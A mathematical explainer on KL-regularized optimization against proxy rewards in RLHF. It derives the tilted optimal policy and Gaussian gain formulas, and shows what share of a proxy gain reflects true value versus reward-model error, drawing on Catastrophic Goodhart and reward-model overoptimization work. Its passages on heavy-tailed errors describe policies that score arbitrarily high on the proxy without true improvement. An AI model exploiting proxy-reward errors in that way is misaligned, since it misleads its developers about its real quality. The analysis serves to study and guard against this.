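# Gaussian and other light-tailed reward errors under KL-regularized optimization

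## The optimization problem and the reweighting that solves it

Developers often train a machine-learning system on a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what they want. The proxy reward equals the system's true value to the developers plus an error. Training raises the proxy reward, but whether true value also rises depends on the error, especially on how often it takes extreme values. As a safeguard, developers usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the system's starting behaviour.

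The running example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning language models to people's preferences. Developers collect human judgments about which of two texts is better and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any text a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its texts score higher, subject to the KL penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether controlling KL divergence is enough to get good outcomes from a reward that contains errors. They proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while true value stays no higher than before optimization. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, then true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

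### The objective

Fix a prompt. The base policy π0 is the distribution over outputs before optimization: π0(y) is the probability that the untuned model answers the prompt with the text y. A policy π is any other distribution over the same outputs. Each output has a proxy reward U(y), a true value V(y) and an error X(y), with

U = V + X.

The equation requires no assumption because X is defined as U minus V. In experiments, a second, more trusted reward model usually stands in for V, and researchers call its score the gold reward.

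The KL divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)],

the average log-ratio of new to old probability, taken over the outputs of the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the base policy lands in some set of outputs one time in a thousand. A policy that always lands there, and keeps the relative probabilities within the set, has a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

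The optimization problem is to choose π so as to maximize

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where the mean is over outputs of π and the KL coefficient β is the price per nat. In training, developers average this quantity over many prompts, but each prompt has its own distribution over outputs, so one can solve the problem prompt by prompt.

Researchers give different reasons for the penalty. Kwa and colleagues describe its main purpose as limiting the damage from reward errors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from a problem that would arise even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and a language model that can write only one text is of little use. They trace the objective back to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017, before RLHF made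 it common.

V and X are fixed numbers for any given text, and are random only because the text is drawn from a policy. "The distribution of the error" therefore means the spread of X across the texts that the base policy would write, not disagreement among annotators or noise between runs of the reward model. V and X are independent if, among outputs of the base policy, knowing an output's true value gives no information about its error. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, and long answers also tend to be better or worse than short ones, V and X are not independent. Even if V and X are independent under the base policy, they could be correlated under another policy that favours exactly those good outputs that have large errors.

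### The optimal policy

Write λ = 1/β for the tilt strength. Putting the definition of KL divergence into the objective and taking out a factor of β gives

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β Σ π(y) log[π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / π(y)].

The numerator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z = Σ π0(y) exp(λU(y)) be its sum, and define

πλ(y) = π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / Z.

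Replacing the numerator by Z · πλ(y) splits the logarithm in two, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πλ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals πλ. So πλ is the unique optimum, where the objective equals β log Z, and any other policy falls short by exactly β times its KL divergence from πλ. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortfall to measure what a developer loses by optimizing the wrong reward.

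*Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) attributes the essence of this argument to Gibbs's work on the foundations of statistical physics. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same algebra for an agent's whole trajectory rather than a single text. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(λU) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends that reading to training with verifiable rewards, so the formula is not specific to human feedback.

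Exponential tilting, as statisticians call this operation, multiplies each output's base probability by exp(λU) and renormalizes. If one output scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(λ), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the resulting distribution, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. An output with zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability after tilting.

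Developers often set a limit on the KL divergence instead of fixing the penalty coefficient β, or keep adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. The solution still has the same form. If some policy had a higher mean reward than πλ at no greater divergence, it would also score higher on the penalized objective, which is impossible because πλ maximizes that objective. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalence from convex duality and use it to plot the highest attainable reward against KL divergence.

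In their experiments on a summarization task and a safety task, three widely used training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) stayed well below that curve at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search over settings. The tilted policy is the target of training, so results about it may not apply in detail to a model that falls short of it.

One can, however, study the target without training. For each prompt, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes 8,192 responses from the reference policy, gives them equal weight and then tilts the weights. The KL divergence from the equal weights cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and the method misses rare outputs that were not sampled.

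### The cumulant generating function

Nearly everything one wants to know about the tilted policy follows from a single function, the cumulant generating function of the proxy reward under the base policy:

K(λ) = log E[exp(λU)].

This is log Z from the derivation, now as a function of tilt strength. Its first derivative is

K′(λ) = E[U exp(λU)] / E[exp(λU)],

with both means under the base policy. The ratio is a weighted average of U whose weights are those of the tilted policy, so K′(λ) is the mean of U after tilting. Differentiating again gives the tilted mean of U² minus the square of the tilted mean of U, so K″(λ) is the variance of U after tilting.

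For the KL cost, note that the log-ratio of tilted to base probability at any output is λU − K(λ). Averaging that over the tilted policy gives

KL(πλ ‖ π0) = λK′(λ) − K(λ).

For example, suppose the base policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5, so λ = 2. Then E[exp(2U)] = 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.64, and K(2) = 0.494. The tilted policy earns the reward with probability 0.739 / 1.64 = 0.451, and its KL divergence is 2 × 0.451 − 0.494 = 0.408 nats. The penalized objective is 0.451 − 0.5 × 0.408 = 0.247, which equals β · K(2), as derived.

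The mean proxy reward has derivative K″(λ), which is a variance and so cannot be negative. The mean therefore never falls as λ grows. The KL divergence has derivative λK″(λ), so at the optimum the mean proxy reward rises at a rate of 1/λ = β per nat of KL divergence. Both facts concern U alone, so they don't determine how a gain in U divides between V and X.

Notation varies across papers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write λ for the β used here, and Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for the λ used here.

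### Tail classes, and when an optimum exists

The derivation assumed that Z is finite, but Z may be infinite when rewards are unbounded. Tilting multiplies the probability of an output with reward x by exp(λx), so Z is finite only if the upper tail of the reward under the base policy, P(U > x) for large x, falls fast enough to offset this factor.

Kwa and colleagues define a tail as heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(tx) · P(U > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. The Pareto distribution, whose tail is a power of x, is the standard example. An exponential tail falls like exp(−cx) for some c. A super-exponentially light tail falls faster than exp(−cx) for every c, so K(λ) is finite for every positive λ. Gaussian rewards, bounded rewards and Poisson counts all have super-exponentially light tails. The same definitions apply to V and X separately.

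| Tail class | Example | K(λ) for λ > 0 | An optimum exists for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Pareto: P(U > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 | infinite | no β |
| Exponential | exponential with rate c | −log(1 − λ/c) if λ < c, otherwise infinite | β > 1/c |
| Super-exponentially light | Gaussian, mean μ, variance σ² | μλ + σ²λ²/2 | every β > 0 |
| Super-exponentially light | bounded, never above M | at most λM | every β > 0 |
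| Super-exponentially light | Poisson, mean m | m(exp(λ) − 1) | every β > 0 |

If K is infinite, no policy is optimal. Suppose we cap the reward at some level M. The capped reward has a finite K, so by the derivation above it has an optimal policy, with value β log E[exp(λ · min(U, M))]. That policy scores at least as well on the original reward, because the original is never lower than the capped one. If E[exp(λU)] is infinite, these values grow without limit as M rises, so for every policy there is a better one. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) shows more generally that for any reward bounded above or below, the supremum of the objective is β log E[exp(λU)], whether or not it is finite.

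The exponential class illustrates the threshold. Take rate 1, so the base mean is 1. Tilting the distribution up to mean m gives a KL divergence of m − 1 − log m nats. At β = 2 the objective is 2 + 2 log m − m, which peaks at m = 2. At β = 0.5 it is (m + 1 + log m)/2, which increases without bound. When β is low enough, raising the mean always adds more to the expected reward than to the KL penalty.

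With a Pareto tail, no KL penalty is strong enough to keep the objective bounded. Take the Pareto distribution in the table, whose mean is 2, and move 1% of the probability to rewards above 1,000. The mean rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. Moving one part in 100,000 to rewards above a million also raises the mean by about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues' proof for heavy tails generalizes this construction. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (Buhai, 2026) has the same restriction on tails in an economic design problem with a KL penalty, where some scores require a baseline tail light enough for the tilt to be integrable.

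Tail terminology varies between papers. Kwa and colleagues divide tails into heavy and light, and their light tails include the exponential class, for which the optimum no longer exists once β is small enough. Any statement about the limit β → 0 therefore needs the narrower super-exponential class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, grade tails by an exponent θ, with P(|U| ≥ x) at most 2 exp(−(x/s)^θ) for some scale s. A tail is sub-Gaussian at θ = 2, sub-exponential at θ = 1 and heavy at anything below 1. A tail that meets the bound with θ above 1 is super-exponentially light, but the converse fails. The Poisson tail falls roughly like exp(−x log x), which is too slow for any θ above 1, yet its K is finite everywhere. Kwa and colleagues also use "subexponential" for a slightly stronger condition than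 heavy-tailed, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues mean by it.

None of these infinities can occur for an actual language model. Texts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary form a finite set, so rewards are bounded and Z is finite, as Dandapanthula and colleagues note of their own setting. Korbak and colleagues' derivation instead avoids the problem by assuming that the reward is never positive. The tail classes still matter because a bound can be too high to have any practical effect. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. For such a reward, an optimum exists at every β, but when β is small enough, the optimum may put most of its probability on a few extreme outputs that the base policy would almost never produce.

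## How tilting moves a Gaussian reward

Suppose the proxy reward U is Gaussian under the base policy, with mean μ and variance σ². Tilting produces another Gaussian with the same variance and a higher mean. The increase in the mean and the KL divergence from the base policy have short exact formulas, which also hold in a limit or approximately for many non-Gaussian rewards.

### The shift in the mean

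Up to a constant factor, the base density at reward x is exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies it by exp(λx), so the exponent becomes

−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + λx.

Completing the square in x turns this into

−(x − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²) + λμ + λ²σ²/2.

The last two terms don't depend on x, so they disappear when we renormalize. (Their sum is K(λ).) The first term is the exponent of a Gaussian with mean μ + λσ² and variance σ². Since λ = 1/β, tilting takes

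N(μ, σ²) to N(μ + σ²/β, σ²).

Tilting shifts the bell curve to the right without changing its shape. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the mean rises by 2, to a reward that only 2.3% of base outputs exceed.

The derivatives of K(λ) give the same answer, with tilted mean K′(λ) = μ + λσ² and tilted variance K″(λ) = σ² at every λ. Apart from constants, only Gaussian rewards have the same variance at every tilt strength, because only they have a quadratic K. An exponential reward with rate c becomes an exponential with rate c − λ, so its mean and spread both grow without bound as λ approaches c. A reward that equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.09 under the base policy and about 0.25 at λ = 2. At large λ its variance falls towards zero, because almost every output then has reward 1.

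### Why the shift grows with the variance

The shift λσ² is proportional to σ² for two reasons. Outputs one standard deviation above the mean have rewards 2σ higher than outputs one standard deviation below it, so tilting multiplies the odds of the higher outputs relative to the lower ones by exp(2λσ), and more probability moves when σ is larger. That probability also moves a distance proportional to σ.

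The shift in the mean also follows from the natural parameter of an exponential family, which is the coefficient of x in the exponent of the density. As *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026) sets out, tilting by exp(λx) adds λ to that coefficient and leaves the family unchanged. For a Gaussian with fixed variance, the coefficient is μ/σ², so adding λ to it adds λσ² to μ. In the Bayesian reading of the tilt, a base policy with little variance in reward is a confident prior, so the same evidence moves it less.

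If all the answers to a prompt score about the same, tilting has almost no effect on the mean reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance under the current policy also slows training, because it makes the gradient of the RLHF objective vanish.

The scale of the reward matters only through the ratio σ/β. Doubling every reward doubles σ and has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. β is therefore a poor measure of how hard a developer is optimizing unless the spread of the rewards is also reported.

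### The cost in nats

The general formula for the KL divergence of the tilted policy is λK′(λ) − K(λ). For a Gaussian reward this is

λ(μ + λσ²) − μλ − λ²σ²/2 = λ²σ²/2 = σ²/(2β²).

This divergence between the tilted and base distributions is the same over outputs as over rewards, because the log-ratio of their probabilities depends only on the output's reward.

The formula implies that σ/β = √(2 KL). The gain is σ²/β, or σ times σ/β, so

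gain = σ√(2 KL).

For σ = 1 the numbers are:

| β | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Base outputs that score above the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. The penalty at the optimum, β · KL, is σ²/(2β), which is half the gain, so the penalized objective improves by half as much as the mean reward. The bottom row is an extrapolation that nobody could check on a real model, because it depends on the reward being Gaussian ten standard deviations from the mean.

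Developers usually apply one β to many prompts, but the spread of rewards varies by prompt. A prompt with σ = 2 gets four times the gain and uses four times the KL divergence of a prompt with σ = 1. If we average both formulas over prompts, the square-root law still holds, with σ² replaced by the average variance within a prompt. Differences in mean reward between prompts don't affect this result, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the tilt. A histogram of rewards pooled over many prompts includes those differences, so its standard deviation is larger than the σ in the law.

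### A ceiling for sub-Gaussian rewards

A reward is sub-Gaussian with constant s if

log E[exp(λ(U − μ))] ≤ λ²s²/2 for every real λ,

with the mean under the base policy. In words, the centred reward has a cumulant generating function no larger than that of a Gaussian with variance s². For such rewards, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that no policy can gain more than s√(2 KL).

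The proof needs one inequality, which the derivation of the optimal policy already supplies. With β = 1 and any function f of the output in place of the reward, the largest possible value of the penalized objective is log E[exp(f)]. Every policy π therefore satisfies

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π0) + log E[exp(f)],

where the last mean is under the base policy. This is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Now take f = λ(U − μ) for some positive λ. The left side is λ times the gain of π, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to λ²s²/2. Dividing by λ gives

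gain ≤ KL/λ + λs²/2.

The inequality holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that minimizes the right side, λ = √(2 KL)/s. Both terms then equal s√(KL/2), and their sum is s√(2 KL).

The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so the ceiling applies to the tilted policy, a half-trained model and a policy that picks the best of several samples. Mroueh concludes that no algorithm can exceed it. For a Gaussian reward, s = σ and the tilted policy reaches the ceiling at every KL divergence.

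*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same proof in a model where a policy chooses among responses with Gaussian rewards. It traces the square root to work by Russo and Zou (2016) on selection bias in data analysis. An analyst who looks at many noisy results before choosing which to report introduces a bias, and a similar bound limits its size.

The constant s², which Mroueh calls a variance, is at least as large as the ordinary variance and can be much larger. The earlier example reward, which equals 1 with probability 0.1, has a standard deviation of 0.3. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy gains 0.351 at a KL divergence of 0.408 nats. Using the standard deviation as s gives only 0.3 × √(2 × 0.408) ≈ 0.271, so the formula with that value does not bound the gain. For any reward confined to an interval of length 1, s = 0.5 is valid, and here it gives a ceiling of 0.452, which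 is above the actual gain.

The argument also applies to functions other than the one being optimized, and it limits decreases as well as increases. If the true value V is sub-Gaussian with constant s_V under the base policy, then a policy at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base policy cannot raise or lower the mean of V by more than 2s_V. A KL limit therefore caps the damage from a bad proxy reward even when the developer knows nothing about the proxy's errors, but the guarantee is weak because the cap grows with √KL.

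Rewards with fatter upper tails can gain more from the same KL. Mroueh extends the bound to sub-gamma rewards, whose upper tails may be as heavy as an exponential's, which raises it to s√(2 KL) + c · KL for some scale c. For example, tilting an exponential reward with rate 1 up to a mean of 11, a gain of 10, takes about 7.6 nats. With the same KL, a Gaussian reward with the same variance would gain only 3.9. Mroueh suggests looking for a base model with such a tail as a way past the square-root bound. That is good advice if the tail comes from true value, but if it comes from errors, the proxy reward rises faster and true value may not rise at all.

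### The exact gain for any reward

The ceiling becomes an equality only in special cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the gain of the tilted policy, which requires no assumption about tails beyond the existence of an optimum. The log-ratio of tilted to base probability is λU − K(λ), and solving for the reward gives

U = β · log(πλ/π0) + β · K(λ).

Average this over the tilted policy. The log-ratio averages to KL(πλ ‖ π0), so the tilted mean of U is β · KL(πλ ‖ π0) + β · K(λ). Now average it over the base policy. The log-ratio averages to −KL(π0 ‖ πλ), so the base mean is −β · KL(π0 ‖ πλ) + β · K(λ). Subtracting,

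gain = β [KL(πλ ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ πλ)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence in either direction equals the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². Each direction therefore gives σ²/(2β²), and the formula reduces to σ²/β. For the reward that equals 1 with probability 0.1, at β = 0.5, the two directions are 0.408 and 0.294 nats. Multiplying their sum by β gives 0.351, the gain found before.

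The identity, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as an improvement on the square-root law, gives the gain of only one policy, πλ, while the law bounds the gain of every policy at a given KL divergence. The identity also includes the reverse divergence, KL(π0 ‖ πλ), which a developer who has fixed only KL(πλ ‖ π0) doesn't know. It contains no information beyond the earlier formula for the gain, K′(λ) − μ.

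It is more useful in a second form that the same paper derives. The tilted mean of U is the base mean of U times the weight W = exp(λU)/Z, and W averages to 1 under the base policy, so

gain = Cov(U, W),

with the covariance under the base policy. A developer can estimate this from samples of the base model before any training. In the paper's experiments the estimate usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but it took longer when β was small.

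### Weak tilting

The covariance form shows what happens when β is large and the tilt is weak. The weight W is then close to 1 + λ(U − μ), so its covariance with U is close to λ Var(U). The gain is therefore

gain ≈ Var(U)/β,

whatever the shape of the distribution, provided K(λ) is finite for small λ of either sign. The KL divergence is close to Var(U)/(2β²), so the square-root law holds as well, this time with the ordinary variance. Heavy-tailed rewards are excluded, since they have no optimal policy at any β.

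Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, worked out the next term while studying a different problem. Lam asked how wrong a simulation could be, for instance about waiting times in a queue, if the true input distribution lies within η nats of the assumed one. Finding the worst case means maximizing a mean under a KL limit, which is the same problem as maximizing a reward. For small η the largest possible gain is

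√(2 Var(U) η) + κ₃η / (3 Var(U)),

plus terms of order η^(3/2), where κ₃ = E[(U − μ)³] measures skewness. A reward with a long upper tail beats the Gaussian law at first, and a reward with a long lower tail falls short of it. For a Gaussian, κ₃ is zero.

The reward that equals 1 with probability 0.1 has variance 0.09 and κ₃ = 0.072. At β = 10 the weak-tilting formula gives a gain of 0.0090, and the true gain is 0.0094. At β = 0.5 it gives 0.18, about half the true gain of 0.351. Lam's two terms, written in terms of the KL divergence, give 0.380 at β = 0.5, which is much closer but too high.

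A square root also appears when training follows some path other than the optimal one. Suppose a small change multiplies each base probability by 1 + εg(y), where g averages to zero under the base policy. The mean reward rises by ε · Cov(U, g), in proportion to ε. The KL divergence is zero at the base policy and cannot go below zero, so it starts out quadratic, at about ε² Var(g)/2. Eliminating ε gives

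gain ≈ ρσ√(2 KL),

where ρ is the correlation between g and U. Tilting is the case ρ = 1. A less efficient training method also produces a square-root curve at first, only with a smaller coefficient.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave this explanation for why reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL in their training runs, and guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound. Almost any light-tailed reward gives such a line while the changes are small, so the line is poor evidence that a reward is Gaussian. Better evidence would be a curve for the tilted policy whose coefficient on √KL stays the same over several nats of KL and matches the reward's measured standard deviation.

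### Tilting a finite sample

The reweighted mean of N sampled outputs cannot exceed the highest reward among them, which for a Gaussian reward is about σ√(2 log N) above μ. The mean can therefore shift by λσ² only while λσ stays below about √(2 log N), or equivalently while the KL divergence stays below about log N. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved more generally that estimating means under a reweighted distribution takes roughly exp(KL) samples, and that far fewer are not enough. For 10,000 outputs, the limit is λσ ≈ 4.3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used that many per prompt and took β down to 0.01, so if their rewards had a standard deviation near 1, the part of their curve below β ≈ 0.23 would reflect the sample more than the model.

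Beyond the limit, a few top-scoring outputs carry nearly all the weight, so a stronger tilt has little further effect. The same threshold appears in physics when averaging exponentials of Gaussian work measurements. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim, 2011) shows that the estimate's behaviour changes abruptly at exp(σ²/2) measurements, where their σ corresponds to λσ here. Drawing a single output with these exponential weights is called soft best-of-N, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. As λ goes to infinity, it becomes ordinary best-of-N.

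## What share of the proxy gain is real

The formulas for the Gaussian shift and its KL divergence depend on the variance of the proxy reward U, but not on how much of that variance comes from error. To find how much true value the developers gain, we have to split U into the true value V and the error X. If V and X are independent and Gaussian under the base policy, true value rises in a fixed proportion to the proxy reward, however hard the developers optimize.

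### Tilting acts on value and error separately

Because U = V + X, the factor by which tilting multiplies each output's probability is a product:

exp(λU) = exp(λV) · exp(λX).

Independence means that the joint density of V and X under the base policy is also a product, p(v)q(x). Up to renormalization, tilting turns it into

[p(v) exp(λv)] · [q(x) exp(λx)].

This is again a product, so V and X stay independent, and each has been tilted with strength λ as if the other did not exist. Both are Gaussian, so both keep their variance, and their means rise by λ times that variance. With λ = 1/β,

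true gain = Var(V)/β,

error gain = Var(X)/β,

and the proxy gain is the sum of the two. Dividing the true gain by the proxy gain gives the real share:

real share = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

β cancels, so the share is the same for a weak tilt and a strong one. The average error doesn't matter either. A reward model that overrates every answer by ten points has the same real share as one that is right on average, because tilting ignores constants.

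The KL divergence splits in the same way, with Var(V)/(2β²) from shifting the true value V and Var(X)/(2β²) from shifting the error X. If a fifth of the proxy gain is real, a fifth of the KL divergence comes from shifting V.

The table compares a perfect reward with two imperfect ones, for Var(V) = 1 and β = 0.5.

| | No error | Var(X) = 0.25 | Var(X) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
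| Error gain | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Proxy gain | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Real share | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correlation of U and V | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| True gain of a perfect reward at the same KL | 2 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The proxy gain and the KL divergence are numerically equal only because β is 0.5. In the last column, only about one base output in 260,000 has a higher proxy reward than the average optimized output, but 2.3% have a higher true value.

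### Fixed β and fixed KL divergence

All three rewards in the table produce the same true gain because the error variance doesn't appear in the formula for the true gain at a given β. A reward with four times as much error variance as value variance therefore does as well as a perfect one. The error widens the spread of U, so the optimal policy moves further from the base policy, but all of the additional movement goes into raising the error. Developers who hold β fixed get the full true gain with either reward, but the KL divergence is 10 nats with the error and 2 without it.

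Developers who hold the KL divergence fixed pay for the error in true value. Write σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations of U and V under the base policy. A divergence of D nats requires λ = √(2D)/σ_U, so

true gain = λ Var(V) = (σ_V/σ_U) · σ_V√(2D).

The correlation of U and V is

ρ = Cov(U, V)/(σ_Uσ_V) = Var(V)/(σ_Uσ_V) = σ_V/σ_U,

where Cov(U, V) equals Var(V) because X is independent of V. The true gain is therefore ρσ_V√(2D). A perfect reward would gain σ_V√(2D) for the same divergence, so the error multiplies the true gain by ρ. The real share, Var(V)/Var(U), is ρ².

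The real share of the proxy gain is ρ², while the true gain is ρ times what a perfect reward would achieve at the same KL divergence. When Var(X) = 4, the real share is 0.2, but a perfect reward would have done only 2.24 times as well with the same 10 nats, not five times, with a true gain of 4.47 instead of 2. The share is lower than ρ because error also inflates the proxy gain in its denominator. At a given KL divergence D, U rises by σ_U√(2D), which is more than V could have risen under any policy with the same divergence. Matching the true gain of a perfect reward does take five times as many nats, or 1/ρ² times in general, because gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence.

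The comparison at fixed β also assumes that one point of true value adds one point to the proxy reward U. If developers first rescale U to have variance 1, then choosing β also fixes the KL divergence, at 1/(2β²) nats, and the true gain falls in proportion to ρ as the reward gets noisier.

### Reading true value off the proxy reward

The same fraction appears if we ask how good an output is likely to be, given its proxy reward. Let

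R = (V − E[V]) − ρ²(U − E[U]),

with means under the base policy. The covariance of R with U is Var(V) − ρ² Var(U), which is zero. R and U are jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. R therefore averages zero at every value of U, which means that

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + ρ²(u − E[U]).

The expected true value is a linear function of the proxy reward, and its slope is the share of the proxy gain that is real. This is regression to the mean. An output with a very high score usually has both a high true value and a large positive error, so its true value is less exceptional than its score.

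The true values of individual outputs scatter around the line with variance Var(V)Var(X)/Var(U). When Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 4, this variance is 0.8, so true value varies almost as much among outputs with the same proxy reward as it does across the base policy, where the variance is 1.

The line settles what happens under methods other than tilting. Suppose a method selects on U alone, meaning that it changes the probabilities of outputs only according to their proxy reward, so that two outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds. At any given score, the distribution of true value is then the same as under the base policy. Averaging the line over the new distribution of scores gives

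true gain = ρ² × proxy gain.

Tilting, discarding every output below some score, and keeping the best of n samples all satisfy the condition. For methods that satisfy it, the share depends on the reward and the base policy, not on the choice of method.

Gradient-based training need not satisfy the condition. A language model may find some high-scoring outputs easier to learn than others, for instance because it can lengthen an answer more easily than it can correct one. Raising the mean of V by a and the mean of X by b requires at least

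a²/(2 Var(V)) + b²/(2 Var(X))

nats. When Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 4, the tilted policy reaches a proxy gain of 10 with 10 nats, of which 2 points are real. A policy that reaches the same proxy gain with 12.5 nats could have a true gain anywhere between 0 and 4. Trained models can fall well short of the optimum, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues found, so they do have room to depart from the predicted share in either direction.

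### The regressional Goodhart identity

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 2018 taxonomy of the ways this can happen, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant use the term regressional Goodhart for the case in which the measure equals the target plus noise, so that selecting on the measure also selects for noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put this case into a formula for reward models. In the notation used here, their identity is

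E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) + ε,

for a Gaussian V and an independent error X. They prove it in two cases. If X is Gaussian, ε is zero and the identity is the line just derived. If X has some other continuous distribution but always stays within δ of its mean, then ε becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as δ shrinks.

The proof for small bounded errors explains why their shape doesn't matter. Take both means to be zero. Given U = u, the probability that the error was x is proportional to f_V(u − x) f_X(x), where f_V and f_X are the densities of V and X. If x can only be small, f_V is close to a straight line over the relevant range:

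f_V(u − x) ≈ f_V(u) − x f_V′(u).

The average error at proxy reward u is then about −Var(X) · f_V′(u)/f_V(u), which for a Gaussian V is u Var(X)/Var(V). The expected true value is therefore about u(1 − Var(X)/Var(V)), which differs from u Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) only by terms much smaller than Var(X). This approximation depends on the error distribution only through its variance. The average error is positive above the mean because slightly lower true values are more common there than slightly higher ones, so a given score is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

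The bounded case covers only errors that are small compared with the spread of true value, for which the real share is already close to 1. It also holds at a fixed proxy reward as the errors shrink, whereas optimization raises the proxy reward and leaves the errors as they are. Suppose Var(V) = 1 and X is uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so Var(X) = 0.75. At a proxy reward 4 above the mean, about three standard deviations, the straight line gives an average error of 1.7, which is impossible because no error exceeds 1.5.

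A positive slope implies that true value always rises with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that this contradicts their experiments, in which the gold reward rose and later fell. They conclude that their reward models' errors violated the assumptions or that another kind of Goodhart effect occurred.

They nevertheless use the identity to interpret part of their data. They fitted the gold reward with curves whose leading term is a constant times √KL, and took the gap between that constant and the slope of the proxy reward as the amount of regressional Goodhart. In the independent Gaussian model, both rewards are exactly proportional to √KL, and the gold reward's slope divided by the proxy reward's slope is the share of the proxy gain that is real. This interpretation is less secure for their reinforcement learning runs, because the leading constant there is not the gold reward's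 initial slope. The fitted curve has a logarithmic term that makes its slope infinite at zero KL divergence, and they say the curve probably fails near that point.

### Distance from the ideal policy

A developer with access to V would tilt the base policy by V itself, at the same β. Call the result the ideal policy. It raises V by Var(V)/β and leaves X alone. The policy tilted by the proxy reward raises V by exactly the same amount and also raises X by Var(X)/β. The two policies therefore differ only in the distribution of the error, which is a Gaussian with the same variance in both, and the KL divergence between them is

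KL(proxy-tilted ‖ ideal) = Var(X)/(2β²),

with the same value in the other direction. By the same formula, the base policy is Var(V)/(2β²) nats from the ideal.

Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, prove a more general version that needs only joint Gaussianity, not independence. They steer generators of molecules and images towards a chosen property, such as solubility in fat or aesthetic appeal, and they often replace the property with a linear predictor of it. Their result relates the quality of the predictor to the quality of the tilt. The distance from the proxy-tilted policy to the ideal is 1 − R² times the distance from the base policy to the ideal, where

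R² = 1 − Var(X)/Var(V)

is the coefficient of determination, a standard measure of how well a prediction fits. For rewards that aren't Gaussian, they replace the variance of the error under the base policy with a weighted average of its variances under a series of policies between the two tilts.

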